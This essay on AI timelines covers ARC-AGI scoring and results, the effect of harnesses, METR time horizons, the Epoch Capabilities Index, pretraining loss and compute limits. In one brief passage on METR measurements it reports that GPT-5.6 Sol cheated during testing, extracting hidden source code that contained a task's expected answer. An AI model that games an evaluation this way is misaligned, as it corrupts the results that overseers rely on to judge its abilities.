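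One sceptic who argued this way in late 2025 put the chance of general AI before 2033 at less than 1 in 1,000. That is too confident even for someone who finds every step plausible, because the third step generalises about current methods and could be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, and a 10% chance of general AI before 2033 in that case, the overall chance is already 1 in 100. The same sceptic wrote that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but AI's results in mathematics have since refuted this.

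AlphaStar is also a poor guide to today's models in one respect, because it could learn only through training. A language model can learn from what is in its context window too, and the dispute is now mostly about how well it does so.

### Two rounds of static puzzles

Chollet based a 2019 test, ARC-AGI-1, on his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps very little.

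AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), even though developers were training language models on more and more text. The ARC Prize Foundation's report on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes the breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The sceptics were therefore right that more pretraining would not be enough, but developers found what was missing within about five years and added it to language models without having to replace them.

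ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but each puzzle combines several rules or steps and takes people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 public competition, which limits entrants' computing power, scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

ARC Prize itself is wary of high scores on these two tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the number codes that ARC puzzles assign to colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Gemini 3 had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. Little in the test is new to a model prepared this way, so its score is weaker evidence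 of how quickly it learns.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly to make such preparation harder. The test has 135 small games, including 110 private ones that are deliberately different from the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

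In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner of the screen, and that the bucket's position determines where the paint goes.

ARC Prize tested how well people do by paying members of the public to play games they had never seen at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of moves they took. The human baseline is the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number of people is even.

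The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. (Read literally, the formula squares the cap too, which gives a maximum of 132% for a level, but ARC Prize's text says 115%.)

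Later levels count for more. If the AI completes the first *k* of a game's *n* levels, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels the AI completed. An AI that finishes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however few moves it takes. The final score, called relative human action efficiency, is the average over all games.

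ARC Prize stops a run when the AI has used five times as many moves as the human median on a level. An AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%, so a score below 1% means that the AI left most of the levels unfinished.

The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is also higher than average human performance, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A score of 100% therefore means matching the people who succeeded. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

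### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at the launch in March, at 0.5%. Two newer models did no better that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and had detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 moves under the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing, and the model never recovered from the mistake.

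The models' existing knowledge sometimes hindered them. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. At the time, this looked like strong support for the sceptics, because models trained on much of the internet could not learn a game that an ordinary person picks up in a few minutes.

The best verified score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in early July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Claude Opus 5 then reached about 30%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By November, three companies had models above 97% in ARC Prize's results table, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score.

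| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most models outside this small group still fail ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which must therefore require something the puzzles did not.

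The best models are efficient only in the number of moves they make. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure reasoning time or running cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game. Astra cost about 17 times as much as a person, although the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly.

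### Why the harness matters so much

Astra's two scores differ so much because only one of the harnesses kept its reasoning between moves.

OpenAI had found the problem in July when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was playing so badly. After each move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

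OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted the principle. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he told critics that testers still may not use harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but may use general settings open to every customer if they report the settings and their cost. This distinction seems right, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and they would play badly too if they lost them every few seconds and had to rely on notes. The higher score is therefore the better measure of whether AI can learn a new game as efficiently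 as a person.

Astra's results support this reading. In the standard harness, its score rises from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves its reasoning, more effort makes almost no difference. The Next Web points out that Astra gets 96.7% there even with the reasoning setting at "none". In the standard harness, Astra apparently spends much of its extra reasoning recovering what it had already worked out.

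The lower score is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down for later. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, well above Astra's 62.7%, so the best models are getting better at this too.

Harnesses designed specifically for the games are weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. When a game went badly, they reran it with a second model and kept the better result. Some of the credit also belongs to the researchers, because they told the model how to learn.

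In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Custom harnesses have become more general since then. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The score shows that fast learning of this kind no longer requires a giant company's computers at the time of use, but not that the open model could manage alone, because Frieder designed the system for this competition.

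### Should pretraining count as experience?

ARC Prize counts only the moves made once the game starts. Chollet's 2019 definition also accounts for the knowledge and experience a learner starts with, and Astra was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Under a strict reading of his definition, the move count therefore makes the models look more efficient than they are.

Systems that skip pretraining give some idea of how much pretraining contributes. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger network, also trained from scratch, later reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*,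 used a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

These results are impressive for so little data and money, but they are far below the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra scores on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because the puzzles and conditions differ. Still, learning from scratch remains much weaker than learning after vast pretraining, and researchers who see sample efficiency as the central unsolved problem have good reason to keep working on it.

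People don't start from scratch either. A 30-year-old trying an ARC-AGI-3 game has three decades of experience with objects, goals and probably video games, plus whatever evolution built in. If Astra's prior experience counts, the tester's should too. The amounts differ greatly, but a developer pays for pretraining once and can then copy the result as often as it likes. For someone who wants to know when AI could take up an unfamiliar job, how much experience it needs on the job matters more than how much went into building it.

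Pretraining also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had plenty of it and scored 0.43%. Preserving the model's reasoning accounts for part of the improvement since then, and better models account for most of the rest. Developers may also have trained recent models on many similar games. ARC Prize designed the private games to limit the benefit of such training, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

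### LeCun and the need for world models

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Text, in his view, contains too little of what people know about the physical world. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, he points out, because years of watching the world have already taught the teenager how things move and what happens when they collide. LeCun wants AI to learn a similar "world model", mainly from video and other sensory data. The system would use this model to predict the consequences of possible actions, then carry out the most promising one.

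The driving example also helps the other side in the dispute over pretraining, because a person who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 17 years of experience of the world. LeCun objects that language models have had the wrong kind of experience, not that they have had too much.

The games directly test part of LeCun's argument, since a player who can't predict what a move will do can't plan. In the spring, the most common failure ARC Prize found was the one he would expect. Models noticed what a single key did but did not turn such observations into a working picture of the game. By September, ARC Prize was describing how Astra, a language model, wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Astra had built a world model good enough to beat most human testers.

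This refutes the strong claim that systems of this type cannot form world models of anything new, but it does little to answer LeCun's point about the physical world. A few rules can describe everything that happens on a grid of 16 colours, and a model can write them out in words or code, but nobody can write out the rules for folding a wet shirt that way. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a long wait for AI that can do a plumber's job than for AI that can do an accountant's.

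### Do small games stand for whole disciplines?

Efficient play doesn't show what the player learned. In *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, Kim and Kim (2026) distinguish between revising one's ideas during a task and applying what one has learned to a different task. They propose testing both with controlled changes. An experimenter might change a game's colours and layout but keep its rules. A player who had understood the game should then play much as before. Or the experimenter might change one rule but keep the appearance, and see whether the player changes only the relevant part of the plan.

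Kim and Kim also warn that a system may succeed by trying many things instead of learning from its mistakes. ARC Prize partly guards against this, because every wasted move lowers the score and random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Kim and Kim's point about carrying knowledge over is harder to answer. Later levels build on earlier ones, so the scores reflect some transfer within a game, but they don't show whether a model that has mastered one game would learn a related one faster.

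The games are also shorter and more self-contained than a discipline. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, everything that matters happens on the screen, and each move has an immediate, visible effect. An auditor may wait a year to find out whether a judgement was sound, and has to learn some things from colleagues because they aren't written down.

In another respect, the games are harder than a profession. ARC Prize deliberately removes everything a model could have read about, whereas law, accountancy and medicine have textbooks that models have already studied. A system could therefore learn truly new things fairly slowly and still cope with most established disciplines. Fast learning matters most for the parts of a job that aren't written down, such as how a particular office works, what a particular client wants, or a method somebody invented last month.

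ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning producing new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize has always said that its target moves. It looks for whatever people can still do and AI can't, and replaces a test once AI catches up, which critics may see as moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. If AI does badly on the fourth test when it comes out, that will be good evidence that a gap remains, but not that it will last.

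### How far has continual learning come?

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model has to remember what it learned on the first level when it reaches the sixth. ARC Prize calls this continual learning, but the model doesn't have to retain anything after the game ends. An employee builds on the same experience for years. Developers are trying three main ways to get AI to do this, but so far none fully matches an employee.

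The simplest method is to keep notes. Frieder's agent tests ideas with short series of moves, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. These files remain available when its context window fills up. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 competition with a system that keeps a complete record of the model's observations and actions, which the model can search with code. Notes take few resources to keep, a manager can read and correct them, and other copies of the model can use them at once. But they help only if the model searches for the right things, and some expertise is hard to put into words. A radiologist who has seen 10,000 scans could not fit everything they had learned into a memo.

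Another way is to adjust the model's weights while it is in use, which researchers call test-time training. This was the breakthrough of the 2024 ARC competition, where it achieved 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2025 winners also used it, and Vakde's network learns in the same way. Training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite some of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This doesn't matter for these systems, because they only have to adapt to one set of puzzles, but it would matter a great deal in an office assistant. Success on ARC puzzles is therefore no evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

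Developers can also collect experience and retrain the model in batches. Frieder's system records exactly what its agents do during play, so that later training can reinforce what worked. One of the submissions switched to weights improved by reinforcement learning after six hours, although none of that training used the test games. A company could do something similar with records of office work and release an improved model every few months. This is slow compared with an employee, who can correct a mistake the day after hearing about it. But every user of the new model benefits from what it learned, whereas one employee's learning doesn't carry over to the others.

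The progress of 2026 came mostly from better use of context and notes. Astra's weights did not change while it played, and Frieder's entry was not trained on the test games. People who believe lasting learning requires lasting changes to the weights can therefore still argue that an essential piece is missing. The results weaken their case somewhat, because many of them would have expected a model with fixed weights to do much worse. But a game is over in minutes, and notes that work for a six-level game may be inadequate after six months. A more convincing test would give an AI system and a new hire the same job for a few months, correct them both the same way, and compare how much each improved.

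## Do measured trends in capability point to an early arrival?

If recent trends continue, AI models should be able to do most well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a month, by sometime in 2028 or 2029. That favours an early date for general AI but doesn't establish one, because most of the evidence comes from software. Many of the tasks that evaluators use are also now too easy to measure the newest models.

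### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR checks the results for cheating.

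Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the time the task takes a human, *T*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log T))

The fitting procedure sets *a* and *b* to match the results as closely as possible. A larger *a* means a more capable agent, and *b* determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

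GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### The newest models have outgrown the tasks

In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, METR couldn't tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

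In May METR added the early version of Claude Mythos, with its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. It warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The 80% figure is safer to rely on because it lies well inside the range the tasks cover.

Cheating has also made the measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its summer release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

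*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR extended its tests in November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that cannot be scored automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

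### From three hours to a month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where *H₀* is the starting horizon and *d* is the number of months it takes to double. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 3.1 hours, a model needs log₂(167 / 3.1), or about 5.75, doublings to get there. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 40 months if it doubles every seven.

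| Length of task at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025. More recent models have improved faster. For the period since 2023, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days with an enlarged task suite and 165 days with the old one, so changing the tasks alone altered the estimate by about a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, estimates three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. It lists a marked slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as one of several possibilities.

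The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but would shift the dates in the table by only about five to eight months. A more worrying bias, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The times for long tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

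A doubling in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked. But this can't explain the rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 12 hours the next February, since both are well above 30 minutes.

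The horizon could also grow faster than a steady doubling. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this eventually. Once a model has the planning and error-correction skills for a job of several weeks, it may need little more to handle one of several months. This argument is plausible for a long program made of similar parts, but weaker for work where someone may discover months in that the original plan was wrong.

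### Why a month-long horizon would not be general AI

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of any job. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is more than two years behind.

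The human comparison also favors the AI, because the people METR times are skilled but new to the project. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. A model with a one-month horizon would match a month of a newcomer's work, which an established employee may be able to do in a week or two.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not an even chance at each one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would gain nothing by running it again on the tasks it always failed. An 80% horizon reduces this problem, but one failure in five is still a lot for payroll or medicine. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort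 the result.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Converting test scores into a METR-style horizon gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model available in September. Naam calculates that this is 177 times Google's internal horizon and 133 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes.

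Some of that gap comes from the conversion. Starting from METR's measured 3.1 hours in May and doubling every four months gives only about 6 hours by September. Comparing OpenAI's 12 minutes directly with the 3.1 hours gives a ratio of about 15. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. If one in five of the tasks researchers hand to an AI is impossible or hopelessly vague, the AI can't reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses this problem, but such tasks are hard to remove from records of real work. Even so, a fifteenfold gap is nearly four doublings, enough to add more than a year to the faster extrapolation and more than two to the slower one. Naam also finds that the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will grow.

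### The Capabilities Index

Any single test becomes useless once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *k*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−k(C − D))

A statistical procedure then finds the values that best fit all the scores together. It can compare models from different years even if they weren't all given the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

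The index has risen about twice as fast since mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures of progress and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, where a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at work under those conditions. If so, the acceleration was partly specific to the kinds of task developers train for, and it shouldn't carry over in full to other jobs.

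In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger breaks the index down by company and shows that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping to build the next model, which would be a reason to expect further acceleration. But agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Perhaps each company accelerated once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic started later.

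The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it very quickly for a while. Once it uses about as much computing power as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total computing power does. A company that has made this change keeps its gains and may keep its faster pace for a time, but the change gives no reason to expect another speedup.

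The index also has no score that corresponds to general AI. Its units depend on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point rise may not mean the same amount of progress at 150 as at 120. Agreement between the index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train for the kinds of task that both measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

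### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures something more basic, namely how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average surprise per token:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

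In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures, which AI companies had mostly kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most advances in AI come from making models better predictors, and that other techniques mainly make use of the resulting intelligence. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not predict what they will be.

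METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. The losses were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The paper fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

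But the older rate is an average over an uneven period. GPT-4 arrived within about a year of GPT-3.5 and cut the loss by 0.08, more than three years' worth of progress at that average rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So the fall in 2026 followed a long plateau, and loss had fallen rapidly before.

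gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI was mostly catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers went on finding improvements. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of ideas and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. The timing fits, and such a burst would fade after a few rounds of larger models. It could also coincide with a lasting acceleration, and a few months of data from one company can't separate the two.

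The measurements have weaknesses too. The set of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss without any change in ability. Companies also divide text differently from one another, so their per-token losses aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict.

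Pretraining loss also doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not a complete measure of ability.

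So far the fall in loss hasn't produced a matching jump in the broader measures. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Whatever the cause, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss doesn't mean that progress towards general AI has sped up by the same amount.

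### What could slow the trends

Much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power, and the supply can't multiply indefinitely. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and new ones take years to build. The chips also need very fast memory, almost all of which comes from three companies. A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and arranging a grid connection can take longer than constructing the building.

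Money may run out before general AI arrives. On one projection, models trained around 2028 to 2030 could use about 900 times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4, roughly a tripling every year since 2023. Growth would then slow unless an AI company had revenue of about a trillion dollars a year, around 15 times Anthropic's rate in September 2026. That much money might pay for one more step up in computation like those the industry took every two years from 2022 to 2026. Revenue has grown fast enough to make a trillion dollars conceivable, but investors will stop paying for larger data centres if customers stop finding new uses for AI.

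A slowdown around 2030 would affect the slower extrapolation much more than the faster one. If horizons double every four months, they reach a working year in mid-2029, before these limits would have much effect. If they double every seven months, they are still well short of that in 2030, and slower growth in computing power could add several years to the wait. Better algorithms could make up for some of the shortage, but researchers need computing power to test those as well.

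The cost of running models could be another obstacle. Reasoning models often do better when they write more before answering, but each extra token costs money. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that costs are rising exponentially and that, for some models, an hour's worth of work already costs nearly as much as paying a person to do it. If models can complete longer tasks mainly because they reason for longer, AI might become able to do a job years before it is worth using.

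Longer tasks cost more for people as well as AI, so a rise in AI's cost matters only if it outpaces the length of the task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that on METR's tasks it mostly hasn't. AI's cost on these tasks has stayed near 3% of the human cost as AI has become able to complete longer ones. At that ratio, a job that costs $1,000 in wages costs about $30 in computing. Even with several failed attempts and an hour of someone's time to check the result, AI would often be cheaper.

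The 3% ratio applies to software tasks that AI handles fairly well. On the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost about 17 times as much as a person. AI could also lose its cost advantage on software as tasks get longer. If the ratio doubled every time the horizon did, AI would cost as much as the human after about five doublings, just before the horizon reached a working month.

### What a longer wait would look like in the data

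A clear slowdown would be more informative than a continued rise, because fast forecasts depend on these trends continuing. A continued rise wouldn't prove that general AI is close, since models might keep improving at software while lagging at other work. The 80% horizon would reach about 83 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, and about 20 hours if it doubles every seven. METR could distinguish between these outcomes if its new long tasks prove reliable.

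| Trend | Result that would favour long timelines |
|---|---|
| Time horizons | An 80% horizon near 20 hours or below at the end of 2027, or internal company horizons that stay under an hour while test horizons reach weeks |
| Capabilities Index | A return to the pre-2024 pace, or a continued rise without better results on work that developers haven't trained for |
| Pretraining loss | A return to about 0.02 a year once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power |
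| Computing power | Companies cancelling or delaying large data centres before 2029 because of shortages or weak revenue |
| Running costs | AI's share of the human cost rising steadily as tasks get longer |

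## Does skill in mathematics and programming carry over to ordinary work?

Skill in mathematics and programming has carried over only partly so far. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. It could also do many short office tasks to a professional standard, and about two in five of the projects in a test built from real freelance jobs. But when researchers gave it real businesses to run, it lost money. It is unclear how much of its office skill comes from training in mathematics and programming and how much from direct practice. The answer affects how soon AI might learn the jobs that are hardest to practise.

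### Why AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, depends on quick and reliable feedback. A model learning to repair faulty code can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. Tests show within seconds whether each repair works, and often which part fails, so training can reward partial progress too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, the podcaster Wiblin calls this "feedback density" and reports that METR and many others consider it the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest.

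Most jobs give much poorer feedback than mathematics or programming. If a café manager raises the price of coffee, the next month's sales also depend on the weather, a rival's opening and many other decisions. A year later the manager may still not know whether the price rise was a mistake, and nobody can rerun the year to find out. A developer training a model on such decisions would get few results, get them late, and be unable to tell which decisions to reinforce.

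AI companies have also worked harder on programming than on any other skill. Customers pay well for it, and it helps the companies build their next models. This effort may partly explain why AI is better at programming than at other skills, and those skills could catch up somewhat if the companies worked as hard on them.

### Does training on checkable problems help with the rest?

Researchers call this carry-over spillover. It could happen because some habits are useful almost anywhere, such as splitting a job into parts, noticing mistakes, or keeping to a plan for hours. If spillover is strong, more training on code and mathematics might be enough to produce a competent shop manager, without anyone grading a model's decisions about shops. If it is weak, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager. Wiblin counts the strength of spillover among the four main disagreements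 between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. He has found almost nothing published on the question, though AI companies may know more from their own experiments.

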